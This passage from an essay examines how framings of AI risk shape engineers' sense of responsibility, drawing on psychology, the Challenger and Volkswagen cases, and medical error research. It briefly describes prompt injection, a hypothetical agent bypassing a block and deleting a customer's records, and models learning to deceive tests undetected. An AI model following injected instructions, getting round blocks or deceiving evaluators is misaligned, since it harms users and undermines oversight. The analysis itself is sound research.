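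The structural frame resembles the larger groups, since it describes thousands of people who could each do a little. A negligence story that identifies whose job it was to test the backups is more like the group with a single listener. Engineers on one team know each other, so they may be less prone to diffusion of responsibility than strangers are. Having safety specialists at a company might make everyone else relax. Darley and Latané tested something similar by telling some students that the other listener worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five of these students reported the seizure in time, but five is too few to support a conclusion either way.

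### When the culprit resembles the listener

Defensive attribution theory gives a reason to doubt the argument for the negligence frame, which assumes that engineers who recognise themselves in a careless culprit will feel more responsible. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster reported that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when its consequences were worse. Kelly Shaver failed to reproduce this in 1970 and concluded that responsibility judgments depended on whether people could imagine the accident happening to them.

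Oksner (1977) sets out the theory in *Effects of Personal Similarity and Situational Possibility on Attributions of Personal Responsibility*, a thesis that Shaver approved. Observers who resemble the culprit and are likely to end up in the same situation play down the culprit's responsibility and put more of the outcome down to chance, because they would want the same leniency if they were in the culprit's place. If observers are likely to face the situation but are a different sort of person from the culprit, they exaggerate the culprit's responsibility.

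The experiment closest to a workplace is Alan Chaikin and John Darley's from 1973, which Oksner describes. Participants watched a videotape in which a supervisor caused an accident that cost a worker earnings. Those who expected to be supervisors themselves attributed the accident more to chance than those who expected to be workers. When the consequences were severe, the future supervisors also said they disliked the worker who lost earnings. An engineer who reads about another engineer's shortcut is in much the same position as a future supervisor, and might call the deletion bad luck and decide that the furniture maker should have kept its own copies.

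Other researchers cited by Oksner refined the prediction. In 1976, David Schroeder and Darwyn Linder argued that people excuse a culprit only after seeing that the culprit caused the harm, since otherwise they have nothing to be defensive about. On their account, the clearer a story makes the engineer's part in a failure, the more lenient similar readers will be. The negligence frame makes that part as clear as possible, so it could lead those readers to excuse the engineer. In a 1972 study, John McKillip and Emil Posavac found that people judged a similar person more leniently after a serious car accident but more harshly after a mild one. If that holds for engineers, they may be more willing to learn from small failures than from disasters.

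The evidence for the theory is mixed. Day, Luxor and Palachi (2024), in *Personal Similarity Based on Dog Ownership and Age and Attribution of Responsibility*, report that Jerry Burger's 1981 review of 22 studies strongly supported the theory, particularly where the experiment made participants feel involved. Their own experiment supported it only partly. They asked 142 students to judge Sarah, a fictional student who had hit her partner. Giving Sarah the participant's age group or love of dogs had no effect on how responsible they held her. But participants who said they felt more similar to Sarah tended to assign her less responsibility, with a correlation of -0.42. Similarity may have made them lenient, but people who already sympathised with Sarah may also have been readier to say they resembled her. Moroi, in *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, asked 153 students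 about traffic accidents and found no support for Shaver's hypothesis in the main analysis.

Results also depend on what "responsible" means. Oksner asked female students about a woman in a mental hospital. Their answers fitted Shaver's theory when they were asked whether the woman had intended the outcome, but fitted a rival theory when they were asked whether she could have foreseen it. The rival theory holds that people blame victims to keep believing that the world is just. Accusations of negligence are mostly about what someone should have foreseen, so defensive attribution may be less of a problem for the negligence frame than it first appears.

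People can also excuse a colleague without feeling less responsible themselves. Shaver's theory is about blame for past events, while felt responsibility also includes a sense that preventing the next failure is one's own job. An engineer who forgives a colleague for skipping the backup test, because she might have done the same, could still go and test her own backups. Participants in the experiments judged somebody else and were not followed to see whether they became more careful themselves.

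### Being more careful than average

Many engineers may never excuse the culprit, because they do not see the resemblance to themselves. In 1981 Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the other people in the study. Eighty-eight percent of the Americans and 77 percent of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. At most half of each group could have been right, if they all meant the same thing by "safe". Psychologists call this tendency to rate oneself above others the better-than-average effect.

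*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross) describes how people see others as more prone than themselves to a wide range of biases. Warning engineers that people tend to overrate their own carefulness may therefore not help much, because each engineer can accept the warning as true of everyone else.

People also give their own circumstances more weight than other people's. *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021) asked 360 people about a hypothetical car accident in which either they or a stranger was driving. Only those who imagined themselves driving took the severity of the conditions into account when deciding how much to blame the situation. By the same logic, an engineer would see his or her own shortcut as a reasonable response to a deadline but think a stranger's was careless, overlooking the deadline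 behind it.

These findings support Bensinger's objection that researchers who do not feel reckless will assume that talk of recklessness is about other people. They also make it likely that practitioners often fail to recognise themselves in the culprit, which is the second step of the chain. But Svenson asked people about their driving in general, and people overrate their general carefulness more easily than they forget a particular act. An engineer may believe that she is more careful than her colleagues and still know that she gave an agent access to every folder last Tuesday.

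### One case or a general condition

Frames also differ in whether they describe a single case or a wider pattern. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared two kinds of television news report. An episodic report shows a particular case, such as a family that cannot pay its heating bill, while a thematic report puts the problem in context, for instance with figures on poverty and cuts to government programmes. Iyengar showed people news broadcasts that were identical except for one report, then asked what caused the problem and who should solve it. Viewers more often held poor people themselves responsible for poverty after an episodic report, and more often named society or the government after a thematic one. The effect varied by subject, and for unemployment, viewers mostly blamed society or the government whichever version they had seen.

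For AI, this suggests that the structural frame leads people to blame companies, markets and governments, while the story of one careless engineer leads them to blame that engineer. Neither implicates the engineer who is reading it. Iyengar's viewers were judging strangers. A closer parallel would have been how poor people responded to the reports about poverty, which he did not study.

The negligence frame can take either form. It can describe the night the furniture records disappeared or give figures on how many companies never test their backups. The single case has a clear culprit, whom readers can dismiss as unusually sloppy. The figures make that harder because they show that the shortcut is common, but they also let each reader reason that everyone does it.

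### Nissenbaum's barriers and the problem of many hands

Unlike the psychological theories, Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability explain why outsiders find it hard to hold anyone answerable. But each barrier also gives people inside a company a ready-made excuse, and some frames make that excuse more convincing.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 when writing about public officials. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, there may be nobody who meets all the usual conditions for blame. In the furniture case, the engineer who opened the folders may not have known that the backups were untested. The colleague who put off the test may not have known how much the agent could delete, and the manager who moved the launch date may have known neither. Each made the loss more likely, but perhaps none of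 them could have foreseen it.

The problem of many hands differs from diffusion of responsibility, which is a psychological effect. Each of Darley and Latané's students could have fetched help, whether or not others were present. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be reasonable for each to feel only slightly responsible. The structural frame describes this situation accurately and so strengthens the excuse. The negligence frame weakens the excuse by identifying particular acts, but it may blame one engineer for what several people did.

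The second barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. The rogue-system frame encourages this belief when it presents an agent's misbehaviour as an unsolved scientific problem. *Self-serving beliefs about science* argues that a scientific explanation can let wrongdoers attribute a misdeed to something outside themselves, and so feel less guilty. An engineer might say, correctly, that learning systems are unpredictable, but not ask whether narrower access would have prevented this particular deletion, which is the question the negligence frame raises.

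The rogue-system frame contributes most directly to the third barrier, blaming the computer. But persuading people that a machine cannot be at fault may not lead them to blame its makers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* analysed 238 comments from people who had judged who was responsible for a crash. Those who pointed out that the car was only a machine generally assigned less responsibility to both the driver and the manufacturer. Perhaps they saw the crash as nobody's doing. These were members of the public who happened to make the remark, so the study cannot show that it changed their judgement.

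The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, fits the misuse frame best. If a contract makes customers responsible for how they use an agent, and a malicious user causes harm, both the contract and the frame place responsibility outside the company.

### Where the predictions conflict

The theories' predictions differ most for the negligence frame. Bandura's theory implies that this frame should make engineers feel more responsible, because it removes the excuses that the other frames supply. Defensive attribution implies that engineers who recognise themselves in the culprit will excuse that person, and the better-than-average effect implies that many will not recognise themselves. Each prediction could be right for different people. An engineer who has never thought about backups may see no resemblance, one who skipped a test last month may become defensive, and one who is about to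 skip a test may reconsider.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having engineers read about a failure and then asking whether they have done anything similar, how much they blame the culprit, and whether they feel obliged to check their own work. Experiments on how people respond to different descriptions of AI have mostly measured other things. If defensive attribution is at work, engineers who say they have done something similar should blame the culprit less. The theory doesn't clearly predict whether they will feel obliged to check their own work, which matters most for the argument about framing.

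The other frames also have effects in both directions. The table lists the theories' predictions, none of which comes from a test on AI practitioners.

| Frame | Why a practitioner might feel less responsible | Why a practitioner might feel more responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The malicious user takes the blame, and an ordinary shortcut looks harmless by comparison. | A visible perpetrator makes bystanders more likely to act, so those whose job is to stop attackers may feel a stronger duty. |
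| Rogue-system | The AI system becomes the culprit, and its behaviour seems to be an unavoidable feature of the technology. | A researcher who trains such systems may see their behaviour as his or her own work. |
| Catastrophe | Everyday checks seem trivial beside the end of civilization, and the victims are distant and abstract. | People respond more readily to an emergency that they recognise as dangerous. |
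| Negligence | Readers may think that they are more careful than the culprit, or excuse someone who resembles them. | The story names an act that the reader may remember doing, and leaves nobody else to blame for it. |
| Structural | Responsibility passes to the market or spreads across a whole industry. | A manager who sets deadlines may recognise himself or herself as a source of the pressure. |

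## What do studies of engineering disasters say about villains and shortcuts?

In most experiments on blame, people judge strangers in invented accidents. Investigations of real disasters sometimes record what engineers believed when they made their decisions, before anyone knew the outcome. One of the fullest such accounts concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

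Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections, helped lift the shuttle. Each joint between sections had two rubber-like seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup behind it. On that cold morning the O-rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

A presidential commission discovered that Thiokol's engineers had objected to the launch in a teleconference the night before, and that NASA managers had gone ahead. NASA had also been finding damaged rings for years. The commission and the press described managers who broke their own rules and gambled with lives to stay on schedule.

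The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and at first believed this account. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that in the thirteenth month of her research she checked the most controversial "violations" against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the procedures. She dropped her hypothesis and spent years reconstructing the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using NASA's documents, thousands of pages of testimony and her own interviews. Her book was published in 1996.

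### How the damage became acceptable

Vaughan found a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from a safety standard as acceptable. At NASA, the same five steps recurred flight after flight. Engineers found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew again. Each successful flight became a precedent for accepting the same damage next time.

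The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded about a twentieth of an inch of a primary ring. Engineers blamed holes in the heat-resistant putty that protected the joint and changed how they applied it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that such fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. In laboratory tests, a ring with nearly twice as much rubber missing still sealed at three times the normal pressure. Engineers used this result to set how much erosion a ring could survive, and judged later damage against that figure.

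More erosion appeared in February 1984, and it fell within the limit. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind a primary ring, which meant gas had leaked past it. Such cold was rare in Florida, and the engineers did not expect it to return soon. That April, gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup for the first time. NASA responded with a "launch constraint" on the boosters, but the booster project's manager waived it before each of the remaining flights. In less than four years, acceptable damage had grown from none, to limited erosion of the primary ring, to gas leaking past that ring, to erosion of the backup.

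The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decision to keep flying to Russian roulette, because NASA relied on having got away with it the last time. Vaughan thought the comparison was unfair to engineers who had relied on measurements and tests as well as past success. But she did not think they had judged well, and called the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

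### The night before the launch

In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Thiokol's Allan McDonald remembers hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F by the morning of the launch, and worrying about the seals. In a teleconference that evening between 34 people in three places, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on a cold flight a year earlier.

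NASA's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning. Thiokol had found its worst soot after that flight, but it had also found soot after a launch at 75°F, and it had no data showing what temperature was too cold. One NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, the company recommended launching.

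This looks like bullying, and some of the engineers experienced it that way. Vaughan accepts that the argument was heated, but thinks both sides were following the procedures that had governed every earlier decision. Those procedures required numbers to support an objection, and the engineers had mainly an observation and a worry. She also found that, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called the seven who opposed the launch but none of those who favoured it. This made the division between good engineers and bad managers look clearer than it was.

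### Why it did not feel like a shortcut

Members of the commission were angry that a manager had "waived" a launch constraint, because they took this to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that the agency was allowing an exception based on that review. The commission also took the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts as a sign of recklessness. Vaughan found the phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

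Even the warnings had become routine. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo that warned of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joint. Outsiders later read the memo as an urgent alarm, but inside NASA catastrophe was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. People who wanted to express real concern used euphemisms such as having "a bad day". Bandura's examples are of mild words that hide harm, whereas at NASA strong words had lost their force through repetition. The same may happen at AI companies whose staff discuss catastrophe every week.

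Other work took attention away from the joints. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive to replace. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. Senior people also received less information than the engineers had. At the lowest level of the review before each flight, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, this had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, with the doubts and contradictory data removed. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because senior people could miss how serious the problem was without anyone hiding it.

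The main difficulty for the negligence frame is that it relies on practitioners recognising themselves in someone who skipped a check, but NASA's engineers had done the checks, written the reports and collected the signatures. Like Bensinger's machine-learning researchers, they would probably have thought a warning about shortcuts was meant for somebody else. The second step of the chain would then have failed, even if a court had found them careless.

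A negligence frame might have worked better if it had told people at NASA "You are accepting damage that your own design does not allow, because the last flight survived it" instead of "You are skipping safety checks," which was false. The first statement was true, and an engineer could have tested it against the flight records. Nobody knows whether hearing it in 1985 would have changed anyone's mind.

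### Four other explanations

Vaughan's theory is one of several about how ordinary work leads to disaster. The others differ in how much responsibility they leave for any one person to feel.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some accidents are inevitable. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) attributes them to a combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, failures in different parts can affect one another in ways that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, its processes run fast, cannot easily stop and leave little slack for recovery. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such systems, even if they are rare.

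One of Perrow's examples is an oil tanker that grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans, which some charts showed in the wrong place. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room and from there into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew spread the fire by fighting it with water, perhaps without realising that oil was burning. Perrow thinks that people can tell operators what they should have done in such a case only with hindsight. His theory gives practitioners the strongest excuse of the five, although it leaves open whether anyone should have built the system.

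The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", the mistakes of people who operate the system directly. Others are "latent conditions", such as poor design or understaffing, which can go unnoticed for years after a manager creates them. In the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records, the untested backup was a latent condition, and the agent's bypassing of the block came closest to an active failure. Under Reason's model, many people share responsibility for preventing accidents, but each is responsible for a particular defence.

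In a 1997 paper, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how work drifts towards accidents. He saw it as confined by three boundaries: going out of business, having more work than people can bear, and losing control of safety. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures drive work towards the third, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it. An engineer who gives an agent access to every folder moves a little closer to that boundary, and is immediately rewarded with a day saved.

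Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the cause "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do locally from what the written procedure says. The helicopter crews had come to use a different radio frequency and identification code from the fighters. Each unit's habits worked well enough on ordinary days, when the units hardly depended on one another, but failed when the units suddenly had to coordinate and each assumed that the others were still following the written rules.

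Snook's account fits the negligence frame better than Vaughan's does, because the units he studied had departed from their written procedures. A practitioner can notice such a departure by comparing the rules with what the team did last week. At NASA, the same comparison would have revealed nothing wrong, because the paperwork had changed along with the practice.

### Culture or power?

In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, Perrow complained that Vaughan had replaced power with culture in her explanation. He thought the Thiokol engineers lost the argument because their superiors overruled them, and that this could be explained without a theory of shared beliefs.

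Allinson (1998) goes further in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book. He objects to her conclusion that the disaster was a "mistake", a word he thinks masks "the accountability of the agents responsible". Krueger makes nearly the same complaint about "accident". Allinson takes much of his evidence from Vaughan, who reports that top officials purposefully weakened NASA's internal safety system. NASA had also chosen Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four on engineering, and nobody told the astronauts about the engineers' objections. Allinson does not excuse middle managers for following the rules when they kept the dispute from their superiors, because he thinks urgent conditions may require people to break rules.

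Vaughan's work contains a reply to both men. In her account, power mattered through earlier decisions made higher up, when the White House and Congress cut the shuttle's budget and NASA's leaders promised more flights to keep their funding. Orders from above also cannot explain why, in the years before the teleconference, the engineers who later opposed the launch prepared the charts presenting the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan concluded that replacing the managers would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures.

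In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed this as an acceptable risk. Different people had made the same kind of decision about a different part. This strongly supports Vaughan's view, and she had predicted another accident in print. The official investigation reached similar conclusions, but Vaughan had worked with the investigators, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

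The dispute over power matters for felt responsibility because which explanation is right may depend on a person's rank. Vaughan is persuasive about engineers and middle managers, for whom the decisions were routine. Allinson's best examples concern senior leaders, who chose the design and cut the safety staff. Explaining a disaster by everyone's conformity to a culture could understate those leaders' responsibility, even if it is accurate about their subordinates.

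Vaughan also obtained rare evidence of how practitioners react when someone explains a disaster without villains. Before publishing, she sent her manuscript to the NASA and Thiokol staff she had interviewed. Her account cleared them of deliberate wrongdoing, but she reports that reading it brought back their grief, their sense of responsibility and their wish that they had acted differently. They said it had helped them understand what they did and why. Only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her, angry that she had left him so little capacity to act.

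The group was small and had lived with seven deaths for about a decade, and Vaughan did not compare their reactions with those of people who read a harsher account. Still, their reactions are evidence against the assumption that a structural explanation must make people feel less responsible. Such an explanation can remove the accusation of bad motives while keeping the reader's own part in events clear.

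### "A couple of software engineers"

Perrow warned in 1984 that accident investigators tend to start by assuming that an operator failed. If they can show that, he wrote, "that is the end of serious inquiry", because blaming the design would be expensive and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Dekker and Nyce quote this passage in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (2013) and add that being able to say what caused an accident is a form of power. They also cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that talk of "safety culture" often makes low-level workers responsible.

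In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed software in its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during the tests but released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

On October 8, 2015, Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, testified to Congress under oath that, to his knowledge, the company's boards had not authorised the software, and that "this was a couple of software engineers who put this in, for whatever reasons" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations*, 2016). Representative Joe Barton, a former engineer, asked whether he really believed that senior managers had known nothing for years. Horn agreed that it was "very hard to believe", but stressed that the investigation was at an early stage.

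Later evidence implicated much more senior people. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists six executives and employees whom a grand jury charged, including two former heads of engine development. Prosecutors alleged that staff had disagreed about the project at a meeting, and that one of these heads told them to proceed even though he knew the cars could pass emissions tests only by cheating. They also alleged that in 2012 engineers explained the software to two senior people, who encouraged them to keep it hidden. One was Heinz-Jakob Neusser, later the brand's head of development. Horn had told Congress that he took the problem to Neusser when American regulators held up approval of the 2016 diesel models.

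Prosecutors also said at least 40 Volkswagen employees were involved in destroying evidence, as Biesecker, Krisher and Durbin report in *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; 6 employees indicted*. In 2017, American judges sentenced two men to prison: James Liang, an engineer, for 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, for seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The longest sentence, four and a half years, went to a former head of diesel development.

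The "software engineers" story was therefore partly true. Engineers did write the code, and some knew what it was for, but the story left out the people who had approved and protected their work. Volkswagen's staff also hid what they were doing, which suggests that they knew it was wrong, whereas NASA's staff recorded their Challenger decisions in signed documents. This difference matters for framing. Bandura's theory fits Volkswagen, where people had something to excuse, better than it fits NASA.

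Horn's testimony also shows that a description can blame practitioners and still be unfair. Just as the misuse frame can shift blame from a company to an outsider, a careless version of the negligence frame can shift it from the company's leaders to two programmers. An engineer who has seen colleagues blamed this way has good reason to hear "shortcuts" as the start of a search for a scapegoat, and may be less willing to admit to taking a shortcut.

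Dekker and Nyce raise a related objection to appeals for more responsible engineers. After studying the shuttle accidents, the management scholar Steven Feldman proposed penalties for engineers who fail to prevent harm, up to losing their licences, much as Sharma later proposed for AI. Dekker and Nyce reply that this asks individuals to be heroes without changing the organization that punishes them for it. For example, junior surgeons can take a course in speaking up, but they still need letters of recommendation from the senior surgeons they would have to challenge.

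### From rockets and refineries to AI

Writers on AI have borrowed from these studies. In late 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay that applies Vaughan's concept to companies selling AI products. The software developer Simon Willison, who had been worrying about the same problem, quotes the essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Both are mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system that reads the text follows them.

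Rehberger argues that vendors treat the output of language models as reliable although nobody can guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies let the output trigger important actions, and usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they become less careful or drop human review, because they mistake the lack of a successful attack for evidence that their security is good.

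The logical point is sound, and Feynman made the same one about the O-rings. A run of successes is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare, and weaker still when no attacker has tried yet. Rehberger's claim about what happens inside companies rests more on analogy. Vaughan had nine years of records showing who found which damage, what they calculated and who signed. To establish normalization at an AI company, a researcher would need similar records of the original standard, departures from it and the decisions to accept them. In the passages Willison quotes, Rehberger describes products that anyone can observe and infers the thinking behind them.

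The concept has also changed in discussions of AI. Willison summarises it as organizations "ignoring safety protocols" and getting away with it. That is close to the commission's version of Challenger, which Vaughan spent a decade arguing against. In her account, people followed the protocols, which gradually came to allow more. Her account is more disturbing for a conscientious engineer than the popular story of negligence with an easily recognised culprit, because having followed every procedure offers no reassurance.

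Writing before AI companies disclosed the agent incidents of 2026, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused harm that made headlines. The Challenger record is discouraging because NASA repeatedly noticed damage to the O-rings, and each time the engineers' response made the next flight easier to approve.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), which gives the personal views of a former ExxonMobil engineer, also borrows from oil refining. Reliability engineers place each danger on a grid of probability and severity. According to the review, the highest risk that American refineries routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For AI, the review uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction. A refinery would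 stop work at once over a danger anywhere near that size.

The figure for AI is based on opinion, as it is in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with bridges. The author admits that no history of failures supports it. The author also admits that the comparison sets the total risk from a field against the yearly risk from one piece of equipment, and ignores AI's benefits. The review therefore shows that AI companies would fail a refinery's test if the experts are roughly right. It has no evidence about whether people who build AI feel reckless, or whether seeing the grid would change how they feel.

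The review's distinction between evident and hidden failures is more useful for understanding responsibility. A driver notices a flat tyre immediately, but discovers a flat spare only when it is needed. The furniture maker's useless backup was a hidden failure, like the flat spare. The engineer who put off testing it saw no sign that anything was wrong, and so had nothing to feel responsible about until the night of the deletion. The review warns that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If they train a model to pass a test for deception, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught.

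The author would like AI companies to publish an estimate of their residual risk, the danger that remains after all their precautions, and knew of none that had. Having to write down a number might make a practitioner feel responsible for it. But NASA had a procedure of this kind, and its managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. According to Allinson, they had started with words such as "remote" and converted them into figures. Feynman used the record of past flights and got about 1 in 100.

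## What happened in medicine when error was blamed on individuals, and then on systems?

For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated a mistake as the fault of the person who made it. In the 1990s, reformers set out to persuade them that most mistakes come from badly designed systems. By 2009, some leaders of the safety movement were complaining that this explanation gave careless colleagues an excuse. Medicine probably has the longest record of what happens when a profession deliberately changes how it explains its failures.

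The two explanations only partly match the frames used for AI risk. Blaming individuals went further than the negligence frame, because doctors often treated even an innocent slip as carelessness. The "systems" reformers meant were mostly arrangements inside a hospital, such as how a ward stores its drugs, which somebody on the staff could usually change. An individual engineer can do much less about the competition between companies that the structural frame describes.

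### Forgiving slips and punishing lapses

In the 1970s the sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months among trainee surgeons at the University of Chicago. His book *Forgive and Remember* (1979) divides their errors into four kinds. A surgeon writing in the Association for Academic Surgery's *Quasi-Normative Error* still teaches these categories to students. A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a stitch that does not hold. A judgmental error is a wrong decision, such as operating too late. Senior surgeons forgave both if the trainee reported them promptly and did not keep repeating them.

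Senior surgeons were much harsher about normative errors, in which a trainee neglected a duty, for instance by failing to check on a patient or hiding a complication. They took these as signs of bad character, and such errors could end a career. The fourth kind, the quasi-normative error, meant ignoring a senior surgeon's personal preferences, so trainees could get into trouble for something another surgeon would have approved.

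Surgeons discussed deaths and complications at regular morbidity and mortality conferences. Bosk thought these meetings helped hold the profession together as well as teach, and VQR's *Morbidity and Mortality*, an essay on the same conferences, reports that his findings remain essentially true. Bosk's surgeons cared most about whether a person who made a mistake had been conscientious and honest, and did not blame people simply for making one. This is close to the standard for engineers under the negligence frame.

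The sociologist Terry Mizrahi found less honesty among trainees in internal medicine. In a 1984 paper she described three defences they used, though many still felt guilty. They denied mistakes by forgetting them or by calling medicine an art with many grey areas. They discounted mistakes by blaming the hospital bureaucracy, a colleague, the disease or the patient. When a mistake was too serious for either defence, they distanced themselves from it, for example by saying that everybody makes mistakes.

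Several of these defences match ways of avoiding self-blame that Bandura described. The trainees used them even though their profession constantly told them they were responsible. This weakens the idea that blaming practitioners leaves them without excuses, although Mizrahi had no comparison group of trainees who faced less blame.

### The worst mistake of the year

In *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?*, Wu, Folkman and colleagues (1991) measured what happened after doctors accepted responsibility for a mistake. House officers are doctors in training who do much of the daily work in a teaching hospital. In May 1989 the researchers sent 254 of them, in three American programmes, an anonymous questionnaire asking about their most significant mistake of the past year, and 114 (45 percent) described one.

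The mistakes were serious. One doctor did not read a syringe and gave 50 times the correct dose of a thyroid hormone, with no apparent harm. Another approved an order in which somebody had copied 80 milligrams of a heart drug as 180, and the patient was found dead two hours after the first dose. Patients had a significant bad outcome in 90 percent of the cases and died in 31 percent, though many were already very ill and the mistakes may not have caused the deaths.

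Eighty-one percent of the doctors reported remorse and 72 percent reported guilt. But only 54 percent had discussed the mistake with the senior doctor supervising them, who was legally and ethically responsible for the patient, and 24 percent had told the patient or family. Many more, 88 percent, had told a doctor who was not their supervisor.

Almost all of them said they had changed how they worked. The most common changes were paying more attention to detail (82 percent), checking clinical data personally (72 percent) and asking for more advice (62 percent). The researchers called these changes constructive. Eighteen percent reported a defensive change, such as keeping mistakes to themselves or avoiding similar patients.

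Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model and found that doctors reported more constructive changes if they accepted more responsibility for the mistake, discussed it more widely, or put it down to inexperience or a difficult case. Doctors who blamed an excessive workload reported fewer. Doctors who thought the hospital had been judgmental reported more defensive changes. On scales from 0 to 100, doctors who rated the hospital ten points more judgmental scored about four points higher for defensive changes.

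This study is some of the best evidence for the third step of the chain, from felt responsibility to conduct, because the practitioners in it described real harm. It also supports both sides of the argument over blame, since doctors who took responsibility seemed to learn more, while those who felt judged seemed more likely to hide their mistakes.

The study has several weaknesses. The questionnaire defined a mistake as something for which the doctor felt responsible, so it left out doctors who had harmed a patient but felt no responsibility. Promising to do things differently next time was one of the three responses that counted as accepting responsibility. Doctors who make that promise will tend to report doing things differently, so part of the link between accepting responsibility and reporting change may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Answers to the two questions about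 judgmental hospitals agreed poorly with each other. Nobody checked whether the doctors had changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that personality might explain why some doctors both talked about their mistakes and learned from them.

Doctors who blamed their workload may have been using it as an excuse not to examine their own part, or they may have been right. A doctor who misses a warning sign because he or she has too many patients won't prevent the next mistake by reading more textbooks. One respondent complained that the hospital's review committee had ignored "the key issues", meaning overwork and too many patients. The same uncertainty applies to an engineer who blames a deadline.

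Accepting responsibility also correlated fairly strongly with emotional distress (0.58). In the interviews with 26 trainees reported in *Residents' responses to medical error*, those who felt more responsible suffered more. To cope, most of the trainees needed both reassurance and a chance to learn.

### Fatigue, fallibility and silence

Aviation had already begun to treat error differently. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared surveys of 1,033 doctors and nurses in five countries with surveys of more than 30,000 airline crew members. Seventy percent of senior surgeons and 47 percent of senior anaesthetists agreed that they performed effectively at critical times even when tired, compared with 26 percent of pilots.

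Pilots had not always been so willing to admit weakness. Mechanical failures fell steeply after jets arrived in the 1950s, and it became obvious that most of the remaining accidents involved poor communication and decisions in the cockpit. Airlines then began training whole crews to expect errors, including their own, and to catch them early. Pilots learned that being responsible included admitting weakness, for example by saying they were tired and asking colleagues to watch them.

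The surveys asked only intensive care staff in one American hospital about errors, so the study cannot show whether pilots would have been more honest about their own. A third of the 182 respondents did not acknowledge making any errors, and more than half found mistakes difficult to discuss. Asked why many errors went unmentioned, 76 percent cited personal reputation, 71 percent the threat of lawsuits and 64 percent possible discipline by licensing boards.

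These answers support the claim that blame encourages concealment, but they show only what staff believed kept people silent. A 1996 study of eight hospital units by the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson gave more direct evidence. She expected the best-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had higher recorded rates. Her explanation was that nurses with approachable managers were more willing to report errors. Eight units provide thin evidence, but the study shows why counts of reported errors can mislead, since a hospital that stops punishing people may appear to become more dangerous because its staff report more errors.

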